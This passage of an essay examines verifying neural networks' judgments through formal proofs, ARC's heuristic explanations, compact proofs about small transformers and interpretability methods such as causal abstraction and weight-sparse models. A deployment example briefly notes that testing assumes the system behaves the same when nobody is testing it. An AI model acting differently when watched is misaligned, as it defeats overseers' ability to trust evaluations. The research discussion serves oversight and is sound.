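Many mathematicians dislike this trend. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) asked whether mathematics was about to be "solved", as many people say chess and Go have been. Three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. More than 7,000 people signed it within five days.

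The medallists called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, understanding. When a person solves a famous problem, the solution normally brings new methods, which others then discuss, simplify and eventually put into textbooks. In their declaration, the medallists complained that AI companies announce solutions too quickly for this to happen, and often without isolating the new ideas or crediting earlier work. They feared that large numbers of "true/false" verdicts could damage the field, because ideas need people who are willing to develop them and teach them to students.

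The declaration's argument is about what a proof is for, not whether the proofs are correct. The declaration accepts that AI systems can solve major open problems, and its argument would be just as strong if every solution came with a flawless formal proof. William Thurston, also a Fields medallist, took a similar position in 1994, in a passage that Collas (2026) quotes: "What we are producing is human understanding."

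Some of the replies accepted the goal but still defended unread proofs. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, wrote that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups (the building blocks of finite symmetry) took decades and fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. Building on verified machine proofs would extend this practice. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, agreed with the medallists that understanding is what matters, but observed that universities and journals have long rewarded people for the number of results they publish.

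Nguyen's comparison is fair as far as certainty goes, but it leaves out the medallists' concern about whether anyone can explain the steps. Different people understand different parts of the classification and can answer questions about them, whereas at first nobody could do this for most of Alpöge's 17 million lines.

Whether someone needs to understand the checked steps behind a learned judgment depends on what they want. An engineer who needs to know whether a controller can ever open two valves at once can use a checked proof without reading it, and a more elegant proof would add little safety. A student whose essay the network marked down wants to know what to change, and a certificate that the mark is correct would not help with that. Nor would such a certificate help someone contest a loan decision or apply what the network has learned to a new problem.

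### Explanations that only machines read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation founded by Paul Christiano, has tried to apply this approach to neural networks. Jacob Hilton of ARC set out the idea in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). ARC wants an explanation to be a formal object that a program can find, score and use, whether or not anybody reads it, whereas interpretability researchers usually want one that a person can understand. ARC doesn't insist on proof, because proofs about a network's behaviour quickly become unmanageable as networks grow. Further evidence can overturn a "heuristic explanation", which may assume that quantities are unrelated unless something shows otherwise.

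Hilton proposed scoring an explanation by adding two kinds of surprise, measured in bits: how surprising the behaviour still is given the explanation, and how surprising the explanation itself is. Suppose a circuit computes the parity of thirty bits twice, once with a running count and once by combining them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and outputs 1 if the two results agree. It outputs 1 on all 2^30 inputs, which would be a surprise of about a billion bits if each output were a coin toss. The explanation is that both halves combine the same bits, and the order makes no difference to XOR. The circuit has only 59 gates, so the facts about its wiring can't add much more than a thousand bits to the score, and the outputs add none because they are not surprising given the explanation.

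A program could use such an explanation to raise an alarm. Developers would collect cases in which a network behaved well and have a machine explain the behaviour. If the network later produced a good-looking output that this explanation didn't account for, the program would flag it. People would need to understand the alarm, but not the explanation.

It isn't obvious that suitable explanations always exist. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turned this question into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. Suppose a circuit has 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and in a random circuit around a thousand of them should give outputs that also end in ten zeros. The chance that none does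 is about 1 in 10^445, so a circuit with this property presumably has it for a reason.

The conjecture is that there is a fast checker that can recognise the reason. For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short string of advice makes the checker accept, while for 99% of random circuits no advice does. The string serves as an explanation, but it need not mean anything to a person. It also needn't be a proof, because the checker may wrongly accept some circuits that lack the property. That matters because most complexity theorists doubt that claims of the form "no such input exists" always have short proofs.

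Later in 2025 ARC set a more practical target: to estimate a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as running it on random inputs would for the same computing time. Progress on trained networks has been slow. In *AlgZoo* (2026), Hilton reported that the largest of ARC's small test networks that its researchers more or less fully understood had 32 weights, and that they had tried and failed to understand one with 432 as well. ARC has explained clearly what an unread explanation could be, but there is so far very little evidence that anyone can produce one for a network that matters.

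### The claim has to be formal

The case from mathematics depends on a formal statement of what counts as right. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the project behind it more than a year before anyone had a proof. The formal version makes an exception for the number 1, which the usual wording doesn't need. The true function is infinite there, but Lean requires a value everywhere, so Mathlib supplies one by convention. Experts had to vet the statement for details like this because a checker will accept a valid proof even if the claim it proves is slightly wrong.

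Even in mathematics, the formal claim can differ from the one people have in mind. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, which came with a written proof and a Lean proof. The paper shows that the two proofs don't correspond, so the successful Lean check didn't confirm the written argument.

Nobody has a formal statement of "this plan is wise". People can write down substitutes, such as "the plan makes a profit in this simulation" or "a panel of experts would approve it". A proof of the first is only as good as the simulation, and the second has the same problem as Yudkowsky's essay prize. People can always write down the statement that a particular network outputs "wise" when given the plan. Systems like FlashProve and Sable can prove statements of this type, but this statement only restates the learned judgment that people wanted reasons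 for.

ARC's alarm avoids part of the difficulty because it doesn't need a definition of "good". It compares new behaviour with cases that people have already judged to be good, so those judgments have to be right. For plans that people can't assess even afterwards, there may be no sound examples to start from.

Most plans contain some claims that a checker could handle. Suppose a company plans to deploy an AI system after testing it, and argues that the tests would have exposed a serious fault. If the fault appears in 1% of cases and the trials are independent, 299 trials have a 95% chance of showing it at least once. A machine can verify this theorem without anyone following the steps. But the theorem applies to the plan only if the trials resemble the situations the system will meet and the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. People have to check both conditions by other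 means.

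## What a checked trace proves, and for how many inputs

A checked trace settles only whether the network gave a particular output. Someone who asks for the reasons behind a learned judgment may also want to know whether the output is right, or whether people can rely on the network for other inputs.

### A flawless trace of a wrong answer

Take a tiny network that should output 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, which is parity on two bits. The formula ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1) does this correctly. Suppose training got one weight wrong, so that the network subtracts the second unit once instead of twice. For the input 1, 1, its trace is:

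| Line | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ReLU(1 + 1) | 2 |
| 2 | ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) | 1 |
| 3 | line 1 − line 2 | 1 |

Every line of the trace passes its local check, so the network does output 1. But the input has two ones, an even number, so the right answer is 0. To notice the mistake, a reader has to count the ones, using a definition of the right answer that the trace doesn't contain. Such a definition exists for parity but not for essay grading.

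The network is right on the other three inputs. To find that out by running it, someone needs a trace for each input and the right answers to compare them with. The trace above is enough to show that the network is not always right. So one trace can disprove a global claim, but it can't prove one unless there is only one possible input.

### A billion traces or 29 steps

With thirty bits there are 2^30 inputs, and tracing the XOR circuit on all of them takes about 31 billion lines. With prompts of a hundred tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^470 inputs. A single trace avoids exponential length, but proving a claim about every input still requires it if the only method is to try them all.

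A much better method for parity starts from the interpretation map, in which line k is 1 exactly when the first k + 1 bits contain an odd number of ones. This holds for line 1 by the rule for XOR. If it holds for one line, it holds for the next, because another 1 switches between odd and even and another 0 changes nothing. Together, 29 such steps prove the circuit correct on a billion inputs without running it on any of them.

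You can check a single run without the map. The map becomes useful for proving a claim about all runs, because it provides a statement about each line that is true for every input. I think the difference between checking one run and proving a claim about all runs is the real issue between people who think the steps need meaning and people who think they don't.

If a claim covers only most inputs, random testing like the 299 trials in the deployment example is an alternative that takes little compute, however many possible inputs there are. But it can't exclude rare failures. If a network fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a one in a thousand chance of revealing it. *ARC's research agenda*, a mathematician's review of ARC's work, describes the key problem ARC is trying to solve as dangerous failures too rare for any sampling method to detect.

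### Reasons that have to hold for other inputs

An explanation of a single decision is often a claim about many inputs. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) imagined a journal that uses a machine to reject papers. An author learns that the machine rejected a paper because it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points. If those two features are enough, the machine must reject every other paper that has them. A set of features that guarantees the decision in this way is called a sufficient reason. If a loan decision depends on thirty yes-or-no facts and the stated reason mentions five, the reason covers every combination of the other 25, which is 2^25 or about 34 million possible applicants.

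Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard it is to answer four questions of this kind for three types of model. "Fast" in the table means the time needed to answer grows only polynomially with the model's size.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features reverse the decision? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Do these features guarantee the decision? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
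| Do any k features guarantee it? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many inputs with these features does the model accept? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The decision diagrams here test each feature at most once on any path, like the 59-node diagram for parity. The other labels name classes of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. For a coNP-complete question, a "no" has a short proof but a "yes" may not. An author could refute the journal's reason with one accepted paper that has eleven pages and small type, but confirming the reason requires showing that no such paper could exist. Finding the shortest sufficient reason is harder still, because each candidate has to be checked in this way.

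A finer analysis in the same paper shows that some of these questions are harder for deep networks than for shallow ones. This gives some support to the view that size is the obstacle, though of a different kind from the depth separation theorems. Depth makes it harder to confirm what a network does across inputs, even though it doesn't make any single run hard to write out.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied the related task of finding a small part of a network that accounts for some behaviour. They proved that many versions of this task are intractable, and that some remain so even when an approximate answer would do.

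All these results concern worst-case networks. If the hard classes are hard, as nearly everyone believes, no method works quickly on every network. But a particular trained network may have regularities that make the problem much easier, and the 29-step proof for parity exploits one. Experiments will have to show whether researchers can find and use such regularities in networks that nobody designed.

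### The largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues ran that experiment on a task with a clear right answer. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, varying only the random seed. There are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible lists, few enough to test them all.

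Each network has one layer and about 8,300 weights. It consists mainly of an attention head, which scores every number in the list, turns the scores into proportions, and mixes information from the numbers in those proportions. Gross and colleagues analyzed one network and found that the score rises steadily with the size of the number, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. In the list 12, 60, 33, 57, the 60 gets about forty times as much attention as the 57. The head then copies what it attends to into the output. Measurements on all 151 networks fit this description.

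Each of their proofs combines a mathematical argument with a trace of a program's run. The program calculates a percentage from the network's weights, and the argument shows that for any network of this design, the percentage can't exceed the true accuracy. Anyone can check this trace line by line, as they could a trace of the network, but it can be far shorter than the traces of the network on every list. The proof's length is the number of arithmetic operations in the program's run.

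They devised 102 strategies of this kind. These are four of them, with averages over the 151 networks:

| Strategy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 2^30 | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 2^14 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 2^13 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without an averaging trick | 2^21 | 2^13 | 34.9% |

Brute force runs the network on every list and requires no understanding of how the network works. The cubic proof, whose computation grows with the cube of the number of possible values, uses the fact that attention mixes its inputs in proportions. A list with several different small numbers can't push the network further toward a wrong answer than the worst list in which those numbers are all the same. Checking simpler lists such as 10, 50, 10, 30 and 20, 50, 20, 30 therefore covers 10, 50, 20, 30. The last position needs separate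 treatment because the network produces its answer there. This method makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the certified accuracy by less than five percentage points.

The sub-cubic proof is sixteen times shorter still, and it uses more of what the researchers learned. The attention scores hardly depend on the last number in the list, and larger numbers get higher scores. The proof can therefore group all the numbers well below the largest one and assume the worst case for them. It works with pairs of numbers instead of the cubic proof's triples.

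The networks are equally accurate whichever proof someone uses. A strategy counts as wrong every list on which it can't prove the network right, so the 70.2% means that this short argument leaves about three lists in ten undecided, not that the network fails on them.

The advantage over brute force grows quickly as the lists get longer. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks on longer lists and estimated how much computation brute force would take, without running it.

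| Numbers in the list | Operations, brute force | Operations, cubic proof | Accuracy the cubic proof certifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2^47 | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| 5 | 2^54 | 2^26 | 94.1% |
| 10 | 2^86 | 2^28 | 91.4% |
| 20 | 2^148 | 2^29 | 88.4% |

Trying every list of twenty numbers would take about 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The cubic proof took less than two minutes. So proofs of global claims about trained networks don't have to be exponentially long, at least for a network this simple and a guarantee short of 100%.

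### What the explanation leaves out

The unexplained dimensionality of a proof is roughly the number of separate values it has to look up because the explanation doesn't predict them. Brute force treats the network as a black box with 64^4 possible inputs and 64 output scores for each, which makes 2^30 values. The cubic proof splits the network into smaller parts. Three of them are tables of 64 × 64 entries, such as the table of attention scores for each pair of numbers, and all the parts together have about 2^14 values.

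Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs tend to have fewer unexplained dimensions, and concluded that short proofs seem both to require understanding and to provide it. Part of this correlation is built in, since a proof that looks up more values takes more operations. I find two other results more convincing. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantees were higher for networks that better fit the explanation of the attention scores. The averaging trick, which relies on knowing which quantities barely vary, doubled the certified accuracy at about the same proof length.

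For example, suppose one part of a network adds a number y between 0 and 10 to a score, and another part subtracts the same y. The total effect is always zero. A proof that takes the worst case for each part separately has to allow for the first adding 0 while the second subtracts 10, a total effect of −10 that can never occur. The proof can rule this case out if it uses the fact that both parts depend on the same y.

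Most of what an explanation leaves out lacks this tidy structure. In these networks, the attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. One pattern, "larger numbers get higher scores", accounts for nearly all of the result. In the network the researchers examined, its strength is about 7,440, and the next pattern's is about 15. After removing the strongest patterns, they had to bound how much the remainder could change the difference between two scores.

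| Method | Largest change it allows for |
|---|---|
| Multiply everything out (the true value) | 1.85 |
| Compare entries row by row, without multiplying out all four matrices | 5.67 |
| Find the most that each matrix can stretch anything, and multiply the four results | 43 |
| Apply the row-by-row method to one matrix at a time | 97 |
| Measure the overall size of each matrix, and multiply the four results | 2,732 |

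On the same scale, increasing a number by one raises its score by about 7. The true remainder is therefore nearly harmless, but an error of 2,732 could outweigh the difference in score between 0 and 63. Calculating the true value requires the compute-heavy multiplication that a short proof is supposed to avoid. In one family of proofs, switching from the row-by-row method to a version that needs less computation lowered the certified accuracy from about 60% to about 28%.

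The leftover parts of the four matrices look like noise. Noise in one matrix mostly fails to line up with noise in the next, so it stays small when the network runs. A proof can't assume this without a reason, and has to allow for the case where all the errors reinforce one another. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short, readable reason exists. They suggested settling for guarantees about the typical case, which is what ARC's heuristic explanations are meant to provide. (ARC funded the work.)

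### Clock arithmetic and permutations

Two follow-ups applied the same approach to networks with ReLU units, which the original networks lacked. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that add on a clock with 59 hours, where 40 + 30 = 11. Earlier researchers had found that such networks turn numbers into angles, but had treated the layer of 512 ReLU units as a black box and tried all 3,481 pairs of numbers.

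Yip and colleagues showed that the layer works out the area under a curve. Each unit contributes one thin rectangle, and together they approximate an integral that has an exact answer:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c))

Here the integral runs from −π to π, a and b are the numbers to add, c is a possible answer, and k is one of a few frequencies the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so the width and position of each rectangle limit its error. This limit is the same for every a, b and c, so a single pass over the units covers all inputs.

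The guarantee is loose. It limits the error to at most 48% to 70% of the integral's typical size, depending on the frequency, while the real error is 3% to 5%. Overcrowded rectangles in one place partly make up for gaps elsewhere, and the researchers found no way to account for this without a lot of computation.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses networks that combine permutations. Given two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, the network has to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. The verifying program takes the network's weights and an explanation that labels each unit with its supposed role, and builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. The idealized network treats all 14,400 pairs of inputs alike, so running it once checks them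 all. The program then calculates a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones. If the right answer's lead in the idealized network is larger than that limit, the real network must be right too.

This took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.2 seconds for brute force. The proof certified at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks and close to nothing for most of the rest. A proof based on an earlier published explanation certified 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues examined the networks where their proof failed and found that many of them departed from the explanation. Earlier experiments that altered a network's internal values had been less revealing, because they gave similar results even for a network that the older explanation couldn't fit. But a failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation, because someone has to turn the explanation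 into a proof, and that proof may certify less than the explanation supports.

The program doesn't assume the explanation is true, so a false one can lower the guarantee but can't make it wrong. Understanding helps in finding a short proof, but people can rely on the result without sharing that understanding. In these studies people supplied the understanding, though a machine could in principle write the labels. No one has proved that every short proof must contain something a person would recognize as understanding. In the experiments, understanding helped, and gaps in it led to weaker guarantees.

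### From toy networks to language models

In all three studies, researchers worked out the proof by hand for one kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate such proofs automatically and tries it on a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple children's stories. A crosscoder is a second network that represents the language model's internal values at many layers, using one shared list of features. The proof compares the model with this representation layer by layer. The error after each layer is at most the error before it times the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a difference, plus any new error the layer adds.

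Under this rule, the error limit grows quickly with depth. If each layer can triple a difference and adds an error of 0.01, the limit is 0.4 after four layers and about 295 after ten. In the story-writing model, the method gave meaningful guarantees within individual ReLU layers but none for the model as a whole. A large part of the error came from features that act on the same unit at once. After the crosscoder was trained to avoid such overlaps, keeping only the strongest feature at each unit preserved about 63% of its performance in the layer tested, up from 10%.

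Other researchers have made claims that cover many inputs but not all. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, sought guarantees for a sentence and every version of it that replaces words with synonyms. A twenty-word sentence with five options for each word has about 95 trillion versions, so they enclosed all of them in one continuous region and checked the region as a whole. They bounded how far an interpretable stand-in for part of GPT-2 could differ from the original within that region. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, similarly extended findings about attention from one input to a bounded region around it.

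For GPT-2, the certified gap grew in later layers. So did the largest gap that Ladner and Althoff could find by searching for bad cases, so the stand-ins themselves get worse, and the certified gap doesn't grow only because the method overestimates it. Retraining one stand-in to improve its guarantee reduced its certified gap by about 90%. But the guarantees apply to each layer separately. Current verification software can't track a region of sentences through all of GPT-2, which is tiny by 2026 standards.

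ARC has given up the guarantee but still aims to cover all inputs. Its target is to match random sampling, which it conjectures is always possible, as the talk *Low probability estimation* explains. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that succeeds for wide networks with random weights. The method propagates an approximate probability distribution through the layers and gives significantly better estimates than sampling, without running the network on any input. Training, however, gives a network structure that random weights don't have, and an estimate has to account for that structure. For the trained network with 432 weights that ARC has so far failed to understand, even matching random sampling would be a major breakthrough, according to ARC's *AlgZoo*.

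## Whether a network's internal steps can be given human meaning

The short proofs about toy networks depended on researchers first working out what some of the internal values stood for. For a larger network, someone has to find such an interpretation map and then show that the meanings belong to the network rather than come from whoever made the map.

### What a computation knows

Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) tried to define when one system understands everything that another system understands. Suppose a large team of people answers questions about a network that forecasts the stock market. Christiano wanted the team to be better informed than the network on every subject, including anything the network has learned but never outputs. The network then couldn't mislead the team with a plan whose flaw only the network had detected.

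Someone has to ascribe beliefs to a computation, because it doesn't come with a list of them. Christiano described several ways to do this. You can ask the computation questions and treat its answers as its beliefs. You can watch a chess program's moves, assume it is trying to win, and infer what it must believe, such as that a certain line of play loses. Or you can ask what an output depends on. If a program prints 1 for some number, and would have printed 0 had the number been composite, you can fairly say the program knows the number is prime. These methods can give different beliefs for the same computation. Christiano required the team to do at least as well as the beliefs from any reasonable method, rather than trying to pick the correct one.

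He had no exact definition of "reasonable", but his main condition was that the ascription must not do the "hard work" itself. For example, someone could credit a program that prints 1 for every number it gets with knowing that 7,919 is prime, but that person would have had to find the prime without the program's help.

"Better informed" can't mean more accurate on every question, because even a true piece of news pushes some estimates in the wrong direction. Christiano's definition uses an outside observer instead. Write E for the observer's expectations, E_A for the team's and E_C for the ones ascribed to the computation. The team's beliefs dominate if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

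E[X | Φ(E_A, E_C)] = E[E_A[X] | Φ(E_A, E_C)]

Suppose the observer hears that the team puts the chance that the market will rise at 70%, while the belief ascribed to the network is 40%. The observer should then expect 70%, because the team has already allowed for anything useful the network detected. Christiano called a system "ascription universal" if its beliefs dominate those of every computation, given a budget that grows with the computation's complexity. He hoped the budget would only need to be slightly larger than the computation's own. An awkward consequence is that the team must know every fact the observer knows.

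The definition is demanding because of how networks are trained. Training searches for a program that predicts well, so the program's intermediate conclusions have some evidence behind them. A team that ignored those conclusions because it couldn't read them would lack information that the network uses.

### Finding out what the rows stand for

One of Christiano's hard cases was a program that predicts events in a room by simulating every atom in it. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation arguably contains a lot of information about them, but its trace lists only positions and velocities. The team needs a rule that connects facts about atoms to facts about people, which Christiano called a bridging hypothesis. It can test a candidate rule by checking whether the rule explains things the team already knows about Alice and Bob. Christiano hoped that finding the rule wouldn't be much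 harder than finding the simulation, since a simulation that explains many facts about people must already contain part of the connection.

Another was a forecaster that uses a method no person would. It fills in a square table of numbers (a matrix), subject to certain constraints. Each row and its matching column stand for a statement, and the entry where a row meets a column is meant to be the probability that both their statements are true. Among all the tables that satisfy the constraints, the forecaster picks the one whose determinant has the largest logarithm, and it outputs the top left entry as its forecast. The determinant is a single number calculated from all the entries, and it tends to be larger when the probabilities in the table are less committal.

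A tiny version can be worked out by hand. Let row 0 stand for "the market rises today", row 1 for "the central bank cuts interest rates" and row 2 for something already known to be true. Suppose also that a cut always makes the market rise. The constraints are then:

- Row 2 is certain, so its own entry is 1, and the probability of "row 2 and a rise" is just the probability of a rise.
- A cut implies a rise, so the probability of both can't be less than the probability of a cut.
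- No weighted sum of the three statements (counting true as 1 and false as 0) may have a negative average square. Mathematicians call such a matrix positive semidefinite.

If m is the probability of a rise and r is the probability of a cut, the best choice makes the probability of both exactly r, and the determinant is then r(1 − m)(m − r). The three factors add up to 1, so their product is largest when each is 1/3, which gives r = 1/3 and m = 2/3.

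| | Row 0 | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Row 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Row 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The forecast is 2/3. Anyone can check that the table satisfies the constraints and that its determinant is 1/27, and the argument about the three factors shows that no permitted table does better. But a reader who has only the numbers can't tell that they concern the stock market. Row 0 could just as well mean "this animal is a mammal" and row 1 "this animal is a dog". Countless interpretations fit three rows, but very few would fit ten thousand rows linked by many constraints, and one that did would be hard to attribute to chance.

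Christiano used this to argue that a careful reasoner could learn to trust the table. The reasoner sees that the forecasts keep coming true and looks for a simple explanation. One candidate is that the rows stand for certain statements about the world, and that real situations tend to match tables with a large determinant. This explains both why the constraints look like facts people already know and why the forecasts are good, and it is simpler than assuming two separate coincidences. Christiano called the whole discussion speculative and said he was much more worried about opaque computations that "just work" than about AI systems that design other AI systems.

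He didn't think the team could rely on a general argument for why the method works, so they would have to judge whether to trust the interpretation by its track record. A comprehensible version of the argument might be far longer than the method, and other successful methods may have no such argument.

One commenter objected that outputs alone never determine beliefs, because a strange output may come from a strange belief or from faulty reasoning. Whoever ascribes the beliefs has to decide how rational the system is, and so would be "prescribing" them instead. This objection becomes more serious the more freedom an interpreter has.

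### Readings that fit anything

Philosophers have long debated whether a waterfall could count as playing chess, given a suitable rule for translating the motion of the water into moves. In a 2011 essay, Scott Aaronson suggested writing a program that plays chess by consulting the waterfall through the translation rule, then asking whether playing chess would be any harder for the program without the waterfall. If it wouldn't be, the translation rule is computing the moves. This test is close to Christiano's condition about the hard work.

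Researchers have a stricter test than translation alone. Suppose they think that part of a network's internal state holds the parity of the first two of four bits. They run the network on two inputs, take that part of the state from one run and paste it into the other. If they are right, the output should match what the running-count algorithm would give after the same swap. The share of swaps that give the predicted output is the interchange intervention accuracy. If every swap does, researchers call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network.

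Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that even this test is uninformative if the interpretation map can be arbitrarily complicated. Suppose a network holds copies of the four input bits and looks up the answer in a memorised list of sixteen, without ever keeping a running count. Someone can still relabel its sixteen internal states so that each label consists of "the parity of the first two bits" and some remainder. Under the algorithm, changing this parity from 1 to 0 for the input 1011 should change the answer from 1 to 0. The relabelling only has to pair the state for 1011 with a state from which the network outputs 0, such as the one for 0000. Choosing all the pairs this way makes every swap succeed, although the count exists only in the labels.

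The theorem covers any algorithm that solves the same task as the network, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
2. Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
3. Every layer has at least one state that leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

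Sutter and colleagues found that the problem also arises in practice, even without the last assumption. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". They tested four sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models. Only the two larger models learn to complete these sentences correctly. With a powerful map, all four matched the proposed algorithm perfectly before training, when their weights were still random. In the largest model, which began to get the sentences right around training step 3,000, an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match throughout training. Linear maps, which can only take weighted sums of the internal values, came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

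The proof doesn't cover new inputs, because it builds a map that fits one network and one set of inputs exactly. But the experiments scored the maps on examples held back from their training, so testing a map on new examples of the same kind doesn't rule out a meaningless interpretation.

Other methods have produced similar false positives. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "activity" related to social emotions, because they hadn't corrected for the number of places they tested. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) collected cases in which standard methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They argued that researchers should always test an explanation against explicit alternatives.

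An interpretation map therefore has to be too simple to solve the task on its own. Changing a value has to have the effect we would expect from its meaning, and the same map shouldn't work as well on a random network. The meanings may still be useless to people, so another test is whether someone who knows them can predict what the network will do with an unfamiliar kind of input. The running count for parity passes all of these tests, but the relabelled list of sixteen answers fails the first because the counting is done in the labelling.

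Simple maps might miss real structure. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks store some information in forms that no linear map can read. They know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow, and allowing too much makes it possible to read a computation into a system that isn't performing it, such as a waterfall.

### Networks trained to have few connections

One way to keep the map simple is to train a network that needs only a simple one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table and erased the rest. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand survived, so each neuron had only a few connections. (A neuron here is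 a single unit, like the ReLU units in earlier examples.)

The researchers wrote twenty simple tasks that required the model to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it while everything else was held at its average value. These parts were about sixteen times smaller than the equivalent parts of ordinary models that predict code equally well. When the researchers disabled the small part and left the rest running, performance on the task collapsed.

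The simplest task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has twelve nodes and nine connections. One neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. An attention head much later in the model uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, copies the value of the second and outputs the matching mark. Someone who knows no mathematics could tell whether each of these steps is right, so this is an argument taken from inside a language model that humans can judge.

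The circuit for nested lists gave a better test. The model has to decide whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. Gao and colleagues worked out that it marks each open bracket, averages the marks over all the text so far, and outputs two brackets if the average is high enough. This average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of open brackets. Two open brackets among ten tokens give 0.2, but among a hundred tokens they give only 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among ten. The researchers predicted that a long nested list would make the model output one bracket instead of two, and that unmatched brackets in an earlier comment would make it output two instead of one. Both predictions were correct, and both came from applying the meanings they had assigned to the circuit's steps to inputs unlike those used to find it. Long nested lists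 also caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

The evidence covers very little of what even these models do. Gao and colleagues interpreted by hand three circuits that they chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses nine of them. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections in total, and the parts that the simplified account leaves out have another 1,217. Nobody has explained what all those other connections do. On more complex tasks, the models still spread some concepts over several nodes that also do other work.

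Such models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce a frontier model. They tried to link a sparse model to an ordinary one with trained translators between the layers. When they changed the "type of quotation mark" value in the sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other mark. A second trial, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They also suggested that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

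*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in the ordinary models tested for comparison.

### Whether single neurons have jobs

Researchers at Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons respond to unrelated things. A famous example was a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained second networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate these concepts. But a trained autoencoder is itself a fairly complicated interpretation map, and Méloux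 and colleagues list sparse autoencoders among the methods that can find plausible structure in random networks.

In 2026 several groups returned to studying neurons directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits built from neurons can be as small as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) made the boldest claim. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the early evidence for superposition and now thinks the field misread it.

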